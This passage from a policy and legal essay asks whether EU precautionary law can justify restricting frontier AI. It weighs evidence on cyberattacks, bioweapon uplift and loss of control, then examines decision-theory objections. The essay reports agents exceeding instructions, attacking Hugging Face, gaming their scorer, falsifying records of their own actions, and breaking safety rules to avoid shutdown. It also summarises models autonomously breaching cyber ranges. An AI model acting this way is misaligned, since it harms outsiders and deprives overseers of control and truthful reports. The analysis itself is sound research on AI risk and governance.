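"Systemic risk" could also be read as a substitute for uncertainty, a label that lets lawmakers regulate models whose dangers nobody can yet measure. This reading fits the compute threshold better than the others do, but it does not fully fit the definition, because a risk can be systemic even when scientists understand it well. For example, a well-understood flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use could have serious effects throughout the market. Anyone invoking the precautionary principle would still have to show that the particular risk is uncertain in the way the principle requires.

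Some writers also claim that the AI Act was guided by the innovation principle, the proposal that lawmakers weigh a rule's effect on innovation whenever they legislate. Article 1(1) lists support for innovation among the Act's aims, and the code allows simpler compliance for small companies. The code's recital on innovation is mostly about better safety methods, such as ways to block help with biological weapons without losing useful medical capabilities. Listing innovation as an aim shows that lawmakers cared about it, but not that they followed a separate principle in drafting the rest of the Act.

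Article 1(1) also does not rank innovation against a high level of protection for health and safety, but the slimming-pill judgment gives health and safety precedence, at least where innovation is an economic interest. A company that challenged a safety duty only because it slowed innovation would therefore probably lose. It would have a better chance if it showed that a less restrictive duty would protect people equally well.

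## Whether the evidence on frontier AI passes the courts' threshold

Even if the precautionary principle covers engineered pathogens and attacks on hospitals, the courts still require a measure based on it to rest on a specific harm, an independent assessment and data that support the concern. The three harms that advocates stress most, cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, meet these requirements to very different degrees.

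People who describe these harms often mix observations with predictions. At an event in New York in September 2026, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they have only "plausibly extrapolated" from that knowledge, where experts still disagree (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). EU judges allow some extrapolation. In Pfizer, they let the Council reason partly from rats to people, but they expected the reasoning to start from data.

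### Cyberattack

The harm from cyberattacks is already familiar, so the open question is what frontier models can add to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studies this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the ranges in use. It finished a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

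AISI then built a better-defended network, Zero Energy, without planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models a goal but no method. They designed experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

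AISI listed many limits to the test. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main protections in Windows. The network was small, and no human team defended it. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The missing defenders probably matter most, since a good security team might notice 15 hours of probing. The router mistake matters less than it seems, because real networks contain such mistakes too.

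The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

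In July 2026 AISI worked with its American counterpart on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

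The investigators were fairly independent. Two work for METR and one for Redwood Research, organisations that study AI risk, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and it asked them to examine only about a week of events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

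The net effect of these models on security remains uncertain. AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the European Commission, the Canadian government and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a well-written email to an autonomous break-in.

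Defenders use the same models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, reported that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Those fixes only help people who install them, so the balance between attack and defence will depend partly on how quickly organisations update their systems.

### Biological weapons

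Researchers cannot test directly whether a model would help a would-be biological attacker, because they cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Instead, they use safer tasks that require similar skills.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI models as when they used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

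A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 is more reassuring. They studied 153 novices, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups on the main outcome. Random assignment is a strength of the trial because it makes it unlikely that differences in skill between the groups skewed the result.

The two results are compatible. A novice with a good protocol still has to carry it out, which takes practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. A trial can also find no significant difference when a real one exists. Suppose one novice in twenty could finish the work unaided. With 153 people split about evenly into two groups, a model that doubled this rate would produce about eight successes instead of four, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The models have also improved since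 mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models.

Developers' findings are mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Neither statement conflicts with the trial, because a well-resourced group can hire trained biologists and doesn't need to learn basic laboratory work from a model.

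Such a threshold is hard for a regulator to interpret because, as the UN panel pointed out, developers define the thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification. A company could set a high threshold and then truthfully report that its model had not reached it.

The panel concluded from studies that AI is gradually lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a pandemic "remain poorly understood". It limited this conclusion to attackers outside government because its mandate excludes military matters. The panel was describing scientific uncertainty in the sense used in the Commission's 2000 guidance.

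### Loss of control

By the end of 2026 there was plenty of evidence that AI agents sometimes do things their operators have forbidden. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents separately on how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to avoid detection or conceal the evidence.

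In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls and then resumed most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI doesn't sell AI models, so its account is hard to dismiss as a way of advertising how powerful they are.

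The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents active on the message board during the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

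But the investigators did not find agents trying to escape human control permanently. In the cases they saw, agents that planned to falsify records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The attack also slowed within about a day, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. Although the agents had escaped supervision, they still depended on OpenAI's computers and schedule.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that AI systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Earlier in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that Bengio chaired, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a lasting loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. That review was completed before the July attack. The two assessments are not fully independent, since Bengio helped to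 lead both and the panel cites the earlier review repeatedly.

An argument that ends in catastrophe needs several further steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents knowingly exceed their instructions | Observed in many incidents |
| Agents cooperate and conceal some of what they do | Observed by Wijk and colleagues, with concealment on a small scale |
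| Operators fail to notice in time | Observed in the Hugging Face attack |
| Agents copy themselves or resist shutdown | Observed only in tests |
| Agents hold out against a determined effort to stop them | Not observed |
| People lose control permanently, with catastrophic results | Not observed |

The last two steps are extrapolations in Bengio's sense. They may be plausible, because a more capable agent would presumably be harder to stop. But the incidents of 2026 do not show how much harder, or whether developers' controls will improve faster than the agents.

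### Forecasts, surveys and company reports

Advocates often fill the gaps in direct evidence by projecting a trend. AISI estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. If that length doubles every $d$ months from a starting value $L_0$, after $t$ months it will be

$$L(t) = L_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the earlier estimate implies growth by a factor of 8 and the later one by a factor of about 34. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends, and it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

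A projection of this kind is reasonable evidence about the next few months and much poorer evidence about the next few years. It also covers only what AISI measured. A model that can complete longer tasks is more capable, but how much damage people suffer also depends on safeguards, defenders and attackers. Under recital (g) of the Code of Practice, companies should consider such trends when they identify risks, which seems a sensible use. A regulator who treated a trend line as a forecast of catastrophe would go well beyond the data.

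Surveys are weaker evidence still. When many AI researchers say they fear a catastrophe, their fear is a good reason to investigate and is hard to dismiss as eccentric. But respondents may be repeating each other. After the slimming-pill judgment, a shift in expert opinion also carries little weight without new data, such as the ten patients scientists could cite when they raised the alarm about BSE.

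Company reports are difficult to judge because developers know the most about their models and have the most at stake. The UN panel complained that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly receive the data those companies choose to share. Under *Blaise*, EU authorities need not reject a producer's tests for this reason, but they have to check them.

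A company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation, which might make the claim seem especially credible, but it also tells customers that the product is powerful. Outside confirmation is probably the best solution. OpenAI's cyber rating has some, because AISI tested the same model on a network that OpenAI did not build. For similar reasons, METR wants outside researchers to investigate the most serious agent incidents, or at least to review the companies' investigations.

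### Risks without a scientific consensus

Some critics think regulators have already accepted too much conjecture. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft of the Code of Practice, Hugging Face called cyberattack "by far the most concrete" of the four risks that developers would always have to assess. It wanted the drafters to remove the other three from that list, at least until the next review in two years. It quoted a recent study on biological weapons that found no immediate risk from current models, and it described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that without an established scientific consensus, small developers would have no way to show they had done enough about these risks.

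Hugging Face has an interest in this, since it hosts open models and many of its users are small developers. Its strongest point is that if nobody agrees on how to test for a risk, a large company can produce impressive documents about it while a small one can't afford to, which is unfair. This argument bears on which duties to impose, but it does not show that the risk is hypothetical. EU courts have never required a consensus, and in *Pfizer* the Council won against the opinion of its own advisers.

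Later events have also undercut the comment on loss of control. Sixteen months after it, well within the two years that Hugging Face had proposed to wait, agents that had escaped their operator's supervision broke into Hugging Face's own systems. This was far short of a permanent loss of control, but it showed that the early steps toward one are not science fiction.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of this risk are personal judgments expressed as numbers, and that governments should not base restrictions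 on them.

This objection succeeds against an advocate who says that a 10% risk of extinction justifies a ban, since the 10% has no good basis. An advocate who relies on documented incidents instead of a number avoids it, but only for harms that resemble those incidents. Whether even a tiny probability of an enormous harm should count is a question about how to make decisions, not about evidence.

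Another group of critics wants regulators to pay more attention to harms already happening. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from campaigners and researchers to the Commission, objected that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional while keeping loss of control on the main list. The letter quotes an earlier international scientific review that described scams, non-consensual intimate images and AI-generated child abuse material as well established. The complaint is fair, but the EU does not need the precautionary principle to act on harms that everyone accepts are happening. It can address them under ordinary prevention and still investigate the less certain risks.

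### Evidence that may come too late

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answer the sceptics by arguing that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because developers control much of what outsiders can learn. If a lack of evidence protects a company from regulation, the company has little reason to look for any. Tobacco companies benefited for decades from calling for more research.

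This argument is a good reply to anyone who demands proof before regulators may even ask questions, but a poor one to someone who wants some evidence before a ban, because a company's failure to look for a danger does not show that the danger exists. EU courts also expect authorities to look for evidence of danger themselves, as the ruling against Denmark on fortified food shows.

Evidence may also arrive after the decision it should have informed, a problem the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma. AISI faced a milder version when models solved Zero Energy the first time it was used, after AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it. The panel's own first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

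The dilemma is more serious for some harms than for others. Testers can measure a model's cyber skills on a simulated network and its biological knowledge with safe stand-ins, so they can gather most of the evidence before anyone gets hurt. But they can't stage a permanent loss of control, so the only conclusive evidence would be the event itself, and by then no authority could use it. Yet the case law doesn't set a lower standard of evidence for catastrophes that can't be staged in a test.

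### A verdict on each risk

The evidence on cyberattacks comfortably passes the test. Government evaluators have assessed the risk with some of the newest models, and a company has suffered a large autonomous attack. The remaining doubt is mostly about the size of the risk. This evidence is probably stronger than what the Council had against virginiamycin. An EU institution that relied on it to address attacks that threaten hospitals or water supplies could easily answer the objection that the risk is hypothetical.

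Biological weapons also pass the threshold, but more narrowly. AISI's laboratory findings show that the risk is more than conjecture, and the UN panel has stated what scientists don't know. The main obstacle is the trial by Hong and colleagues. An institution that wanted to act would have to explain why it gave the trial limited weight, and it could reasonably cite the age of the models and the number of participants. A court would probably also uphold a decision to wait based on the same trial. A larger trial with current models would be more useful than further argument. If it found no benefit to novices, the case for precaution would become much weaker, at least for attackers without training.

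For loss of control, whether the evidence passes depends on which risk the measure addresses. The risk that agents will exceed their instructions, conceal some of their actions and harm outsiders before anyone stops them is well supported and easily passes. The risk of a permanent loss of control has some support, because the first steps towards it have happened and experts on a UN panel take it seriously. But the evidence is weaker than in Pfizer, where scientists could observe the mechanism they feared, resistance passing between bacteria. Nobody has seen an AI system hold out against people determined to stop it. EU judges might still uphold a measure based on this risk, because the institutions have wide discretion. On the evidence available in December 2026, though, a restriction based only on the possibility of human extinction would be in real danger of annulment.

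## Whether precaution can guide a choice without probabilities

There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of a permanent loss of control over AI, and the EU courts do not require a numerical estimate. But a lawful rule can still lead to bad decisions. The third premise of the argument for applying the precautionary principle to frontier AI is that precaution is a sound way to choose when probabilities are unknown. Philosophers and economists have debated this at length, mostly in relation to pesticides, climate change and nuclear power.

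### Expected value and maximin

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a much more capable model. The illustrative numbers below measure the overall benefit to society, with life under the restriction set at zero.

| Option | The model would be safe | The model would cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −9,900 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists begin by discarding any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than a particular alternative and sometimes worse. Neither option here is dominated. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, say that researchers broadly agree on this first step, but that there are several reasonable ways to choose among the options that remain and no single best one.

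One of these is expected value, the probability-weighted sum that Lianos criticises. If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, proceeding is worth

$$100(1-p) - 9{,}900\,p = 100 - 10{,}000\,p,$$

and restricting is worth 0. The two are equal when $p$ is 1%, so expected value favours proceeding below 1% and restricting above it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give the general formula for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. In the terms of the table, it is

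$$p^{*} = \frac{G}{G+L},$$

where $G$ is what society gains by proceeding if the model is safe, and $L$ is what it loses by proceeding if the model is not.

If the catastrophe were about ten times worse, at −99,900, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) describes this relationship as a simple rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An advocate who argues from the size of the harm can therefore rely on ordinary expected value, but needs at least a rough idea of the probability.

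Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not require probabilities. The worst outcome is −9,900 for proceeding and 0 for restricting, so restricting is the maximin choice. This holds whether the probability of catastrophe is 10% or one in a billion, and would still hold if a safe model were worth a million instead of 100.

An obvious repair is to give less plausible outcomes less weight by multiplying each payoff by a number between 0 and 1. Dominitz and Manski tried this and found a serious fault. An impossible outcome gets a weight of zero, so its weighted payoff is also zero. If every payoff is positive, the impossible outcome becomes the worst case for every option, and all the options tie.

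### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only in special circumstances. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he imagines a choice between two gambles. One pays \$100 or gets you shot, and the other pays \$50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, the second gamble seems clearly better.

Gardiner takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth. The American law professor Cass Sunstein sets them out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*:

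1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser cannot accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A permanent loss of control meets the first condition, but not every AI risk does. Testers can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, which at least helps to estimate the danger of cyberattacks. Sunstein also thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because people can often give a range for a probability. If that range were 2% to 10% in the table above, expected value would favour restriction, so the government would not need maximin. It needs another rule only if the range includes the 1% threshold.

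One candidate is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered. In the medical case, Dominitz and Manski show that this means comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. If we apply this to the table, a range of 0.1% to 5% has a midpoint of about 2.6%, which is above the threshold, so the rule favors restricting. A range of 0.1% to 1.5% has a midpoint of 0.8%, which is below it, so the rule favors proceeding. Maximin would favor restricting in both cases. Minimax regret makes better use of what people know, but it depends heavily on the top of the range, which for AI may be a guess.

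The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is the hardest for frontier AI to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees about climate policy, and he says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Someone waiting for a drug that a model might help to discover would care about those gains.

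But how much society gives up depends on the restriction. A permanent ban would sacrifice nearly all the benefits of better models, while a few months of testing would sacrifice very little. If the gain from proceeding in the table fell from 100 to 1, the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Expected value would then favour restriction unless a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, so it would rarely lead to a different choice from maximin. This explains why Gardiner's condition is sensible, but also why some critics call his principle trivial, since people hardly need a special rule to choose safety when they give up almost nothing for it.

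Human extinction, an engineered pandemic and a permanent loss of control all meet the third condition. Most cyberattacks do not, because countries recover from them. The condition also requires the safe option to be acceptable, which is doubtful if restriction could itself lead to a catastrophe.

The fourth condition excludes fanciful scenarios, but "realistic" is vague. The EU courts' test for hypothetical risk makes the term more precise. By that test, the early steps towards a loss of control are realistic, while extinction still depends on extrapolation. Replacing "realistic" with a minimum probability would not help much. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the problem for a principle that would protect AI systems with a significant probability of sentience. Nobody can confidently apply that principle to a system without being confident about which side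 of the threshold it is on.

Some philosophers reject Gardiner's approach altogether. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and claims that a handful of practices from navigation do better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the better foundation is to give bad outcomes more attention even when the probabilities are known, rather than to rely on missing probabilities. This idea allows a compromise between the two rules. If a government counted the probability of catastrophe three times, the threshold in the table would fall from 1% to about 0.33%. The government would be more cautious than expected value recommends, but it would still respond to evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely.

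### When restriction carries its own catastrophe

Sunstein's best-known objection is that precaution contradicts itself. He argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a rule against taking risks ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". This goes further than Wiener and Rogers's point that regulation has side effects, because if restriction could also be catastrophic, the principle would both require and forbid it.

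Restricting frontier AI could itself lead to catastrophe. A careful developer might obey the restriction and lose the lead to a less careful one, whose model then causes the disaster. Or a pandemic might kill millions of people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved. The table then needs a third column for such cases.

| Option | Neither choice is dangerous | Proceeding causes a catastrophe | Restricting causes a catastrophe |
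|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −9,900 | +100 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | −9,900 |

Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin cannot choose between them. It would favour proceeding if the catastrophe in the last column were slightly worse, at −10,000, and restriction if it were slightly less bad. The decision would depend on a tiny difference between two disasters that nobody can measure precisely. Minimax regret also depends on a small difference. It favours proceeding only because the largest regret is 9,900 for proceeding and 10,000 for restricting.

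Expected value can still choose, but only with a second probability. If $q$ is the probability that restriction causes the catastrophe, restriction is better when

$$p > 0.01 + 0.99\,q.$$

If $q$ is 2%, the threshold for $p$ rises from 1% to almost 3%. An advocate of restriction therefore has to show that proceeding is more dangerous than restricting, which is harder than showing that proceeding is dangerous.

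Preventing the worst outcome is also a poor policy if it makes a very bad one much more likely. Suppose the loss from a forgone medical advance were 1,000 instead of 9,900. Maximin would again favour restriction, even if the medical loss had a probability of 20% and the AI catastrophe only 0.1%. The expected value would then be 90 for proceeding and −200 for restricting.

Sunstein adds that following maximin could exhaust a society's budget. A society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with serious hazards that are 90% likely, could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely hazards. AI safety also competes with pandemic preparedness and other protections for money and attention.

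The philosopher Daniel Steel offers probably the best reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A measure is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the consistent measures.

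To apply the precautionary principle without probabilities, officials first decide how serious a harm must be and how much evidence they require. They then hold the restriction's possible harms to the same standard. If a plausible mechanism links frontier models to a catastrophe, but it is only speculation that restricting them would cause one, the restriction passes. If there is similar evidence that a ban in one region would let a reckless developer elsewhere take the lead, the ban fails, and officials have to look for a measure that avoids this problem, as an international agreement might.

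Steel's requirement stops the principle from contradicting itself, but it does not guarantee an answer. In the three-column table, each option might fail if the evidence for both catastrophes were equally good. The requirement also works only if officials apply the same standard of evidence to both dangers. They could cheat by demanding strong evidence for the dangers of restriction and accepting weak evidence for the dangers of AI, or the reverse.

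### Manson and Pascal's wager

Neil Manson's objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) applies when the evidence shows only that something could happen. He considers a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to a catastrophe justifies stopping it. But stopping the activity could also lead to a catastrophe, so the same principle would equally justify not stopping it.

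Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and what they give up by believing is finite. The standard reply is that a different God might reward sceptics and punish people who believe only to be safe. If both Gods are merely possible, the wager gives no reason to prefer belief.

In the corresponding AI case, an advanced model might kill everyone, but it might also be the only thing that could save everyone from an asteroid or a plague. If we know only that $p$ and $q$ are above zero, the comparison in the previous section has no answer. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, even known probabilities would not settle the comparison, because proceeding has an expected value of minus infinity for any $p$ above zero, and restricting has the same value for any $q$ above zero.

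This is a serious problem for the argument that Druzin and colleagues build on a "non-zero" risk of extinction. They quote Nick Bostrom's remark that even a small probability of existential catastrophe "could be highly practically significant". That is true in an expected-value calculation, but the result also depends on how small the probability is and whether the alternative choice carries an equally probable and equally bad risk.

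An advocate of the precautionary principle can escape Manson's objection by requiring evidence for each catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a formulation from Steel's book that requires "a scientifically plausible mechanism", and Gardiner similarly requires outcomes to be realistic. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and escaped supervision, so there is some evidence for one route to disaster. Nobody has comparable evidence that humanity will soon need a particular unbuilt model to survive.

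The worry that a restriction would let a less careful developer take the lead is not purely hypothetical, because commercial and national rivalry are easy to observe. That rivalry does not establish that a restriction would cause a catastrophe, but advocates of restriction still have to answer the worry with facts about who could take the lead and how quickly.

### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson's objection is more technical. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes, because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. In the more general of his two theorems, as Boyer-Kassem explains it, four conditions cannot all hold:

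1. **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither risk is negligible, choose the other act.
2. **Dominance.** Do not prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
3. **Total order.** Preferences cover every pair of acts and do not go round in circles.
4. **The Archimedean condition.** If a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

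Boyer-Kassem illustrates the fourth condition with four equally likely outcomes worth +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the prospect worse, and moving ten percentage points from −10 to −5 makes it better by the same amount. The chooser should therefore be indifferent between the original prospect and one with both changes.

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects two of the conditions. One, the Archimedean condition, conflicts with precaution because it assumes that people can trade fatal outcomes against ordinary gains and losses. On Peterson's own account, precaution holds that no ordinary benefit makes up for a fatal outcome. Steel had also objected that exact compensation may make no sense when people can only call a risk "likely" or "very unlikely". Boyer-Kassem thinks Peterson could answer this objection by imagining a better-informed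 person with more precise estimates.

Boyer-Kassem also criticises Peterson's definition of precaution, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. His example is a choice between two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the first method kills the repair team in one situation, with a probability of 10%, and the second kills them in five different situations, each with a probability of 4%. The second method is twice as dangerous overall, but Peterson's rule favours it because 4% is less than 10%. The same mistake would matter for AI, because a model could cause mass deaths through a pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or a loss of control, and a sensible rule would count all of these routes.

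Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, stood by his theorem and pointed out that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned its logical validity. Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained his objections in a rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

Boyer-Kassem's defence of precaution would be hard to use in Europe, because a government that refused every trade-off between fatal risks and ordinary benefits could hardly comply with the fipronil judgment, which requires authorities to compare the two. The EU's version of the principle avoids the theorem more simply. It allows officials to act before the science is complete, subject to conditions, but doesn't require them always to choose the act least likely to be fatal. Peterson himself allows precaution a role in guiding beliefs, or as a general constraint on how people make decisions, and the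 Commission's guidance is much closer to this than to the rule he refutes.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Every calculation so far assumes that the government can list the possible outcomes. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, doubts that it can. Policymakers disagree about what counts as AI, they cannot foresee everything a system will do, and the technology changes faster than the rules. She therefore calls policy choices about AI "decisions under great uncertainty", in which the options and outcomes are unclear as well as the probabilities.

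Nordström writes mainly about narrow AI in public services, but the point seems at least as true of frontier models. It counts against waiting, because more facts will not remove every kind of uncertainty and delay has downsides. It also counts against maximin, since nobody can pick the option with the least bad worst outcome if the worst outcome may be missing from the list. Nordström recommends regular reassessment and attention to how decision-makers have framed the problem. She does not conclude that governments should halt AI.

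Dominitz and Manski try to include unlisted outcomes in the calculation. They build on a suggestion by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that precaution makes sense when one option is well understood, the other depends on "unknown unknowns", and most surprises are unpleasant. Let $D$ be the advantage of proceeding across all the listed outcomes, and let $m$ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the government gives to everything it has not listed. Suppose that in those unlisted cases restriction would do better by at least $a$ and at most $b$. Under their extension of expected value, the government should

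- restrict if $m\,a > D$,
- proceed if $m\,b < D$,
- and otherwise has no clear ranking.

In the first table, proceeding has an advantage of 90 when the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. If the government gives unlisted outcomes a weight of 0.1, it should restrict if those outcomes would favour restriction by more than 900, and proceed if they would favour it by less. If the difference could be anywhere from 100 to 5,000, the method does not determine which to choose.

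This is probably the clearest mathematical account of what precaution adds to expected value, but it assumes that surprises mostly favour restriction. Dominitz and Manski illustrate the idea with climate policy, where aggressive emissions cuts may be the safe option. For frontier AI, building a system with unfamiliar abilities seems likely to produce more surprises than leaving it unbuilt. But restriction could also produce surprises, because nobody knows how rival companies and governments would respond to it.

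### The version that survives

Sunstein's later work supports precaution more than his paralysis objection suggests. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but finds it attractive under certain conditions. In the paper on Knightian uncertainty, he says the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cost too much. He names AI among the problems for which strong protective measures are reasonable if the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

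His approach requires some idea of how much better or worse each outcome is, but not a precise probability. Adding a third option to the first table shows why a rough idea can be enough. Suppose the government lets the developer proceed only after safety tests, which cost 5 and catch 80% of dangerous models before they do harm. Testing is worth 95 if the model is safe and −1,985 on average if it is not.

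| Probability of catastrophe | Best option by expected value |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.06% | Proceed without tests |
| Between about 0.06% and 4.6% | Test first |
| Above about 4.6% | Restrict |

Testing is the best choice over a range of probabilities in which the highest is more than seventy times the lowest, so people who disagree enormously about the risk could still agree to test. Maximin would rule out testing, because the tests might miss a dangerous model and the worst outcome, including the cost of the tests, would be −9,905. Maximin does not account for making a catastrophe much less likely, which is a good reason not to use it to choose among practical safety measures.

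The result depends on how good the tests are. If they caught only 20% of dangerous models, full restriction would become the best option at about 1.2% instead of 4.6%. The tests must also be safe to run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation at the time.

The precautionary principle withstands these objections only as a limited permission to act. An authority may take a measure against a catastrophe whose probability it cannot estimate if there is evidence of a specific way the catastrophe could happen, and if the measure sacrifices little compared with the harm it might prevent. There must also be no such evidence of a way the measure could itself cause a comparable catastrophe. Among the measures that meet these conditions, the authority should choose the effective one that sacrifices the least.

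This version supports the third premise for modest measures against a loss of control or an engineered pandemic. It does not support banning frontier models merely because someone can describe a terrible outcome. Advocates of a ban would have to argue that the danger is fairly likely, or that milder measures would not work, so they cannot entirely avoid the question of probability.

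## The innovation principle and its case against precaution for AI

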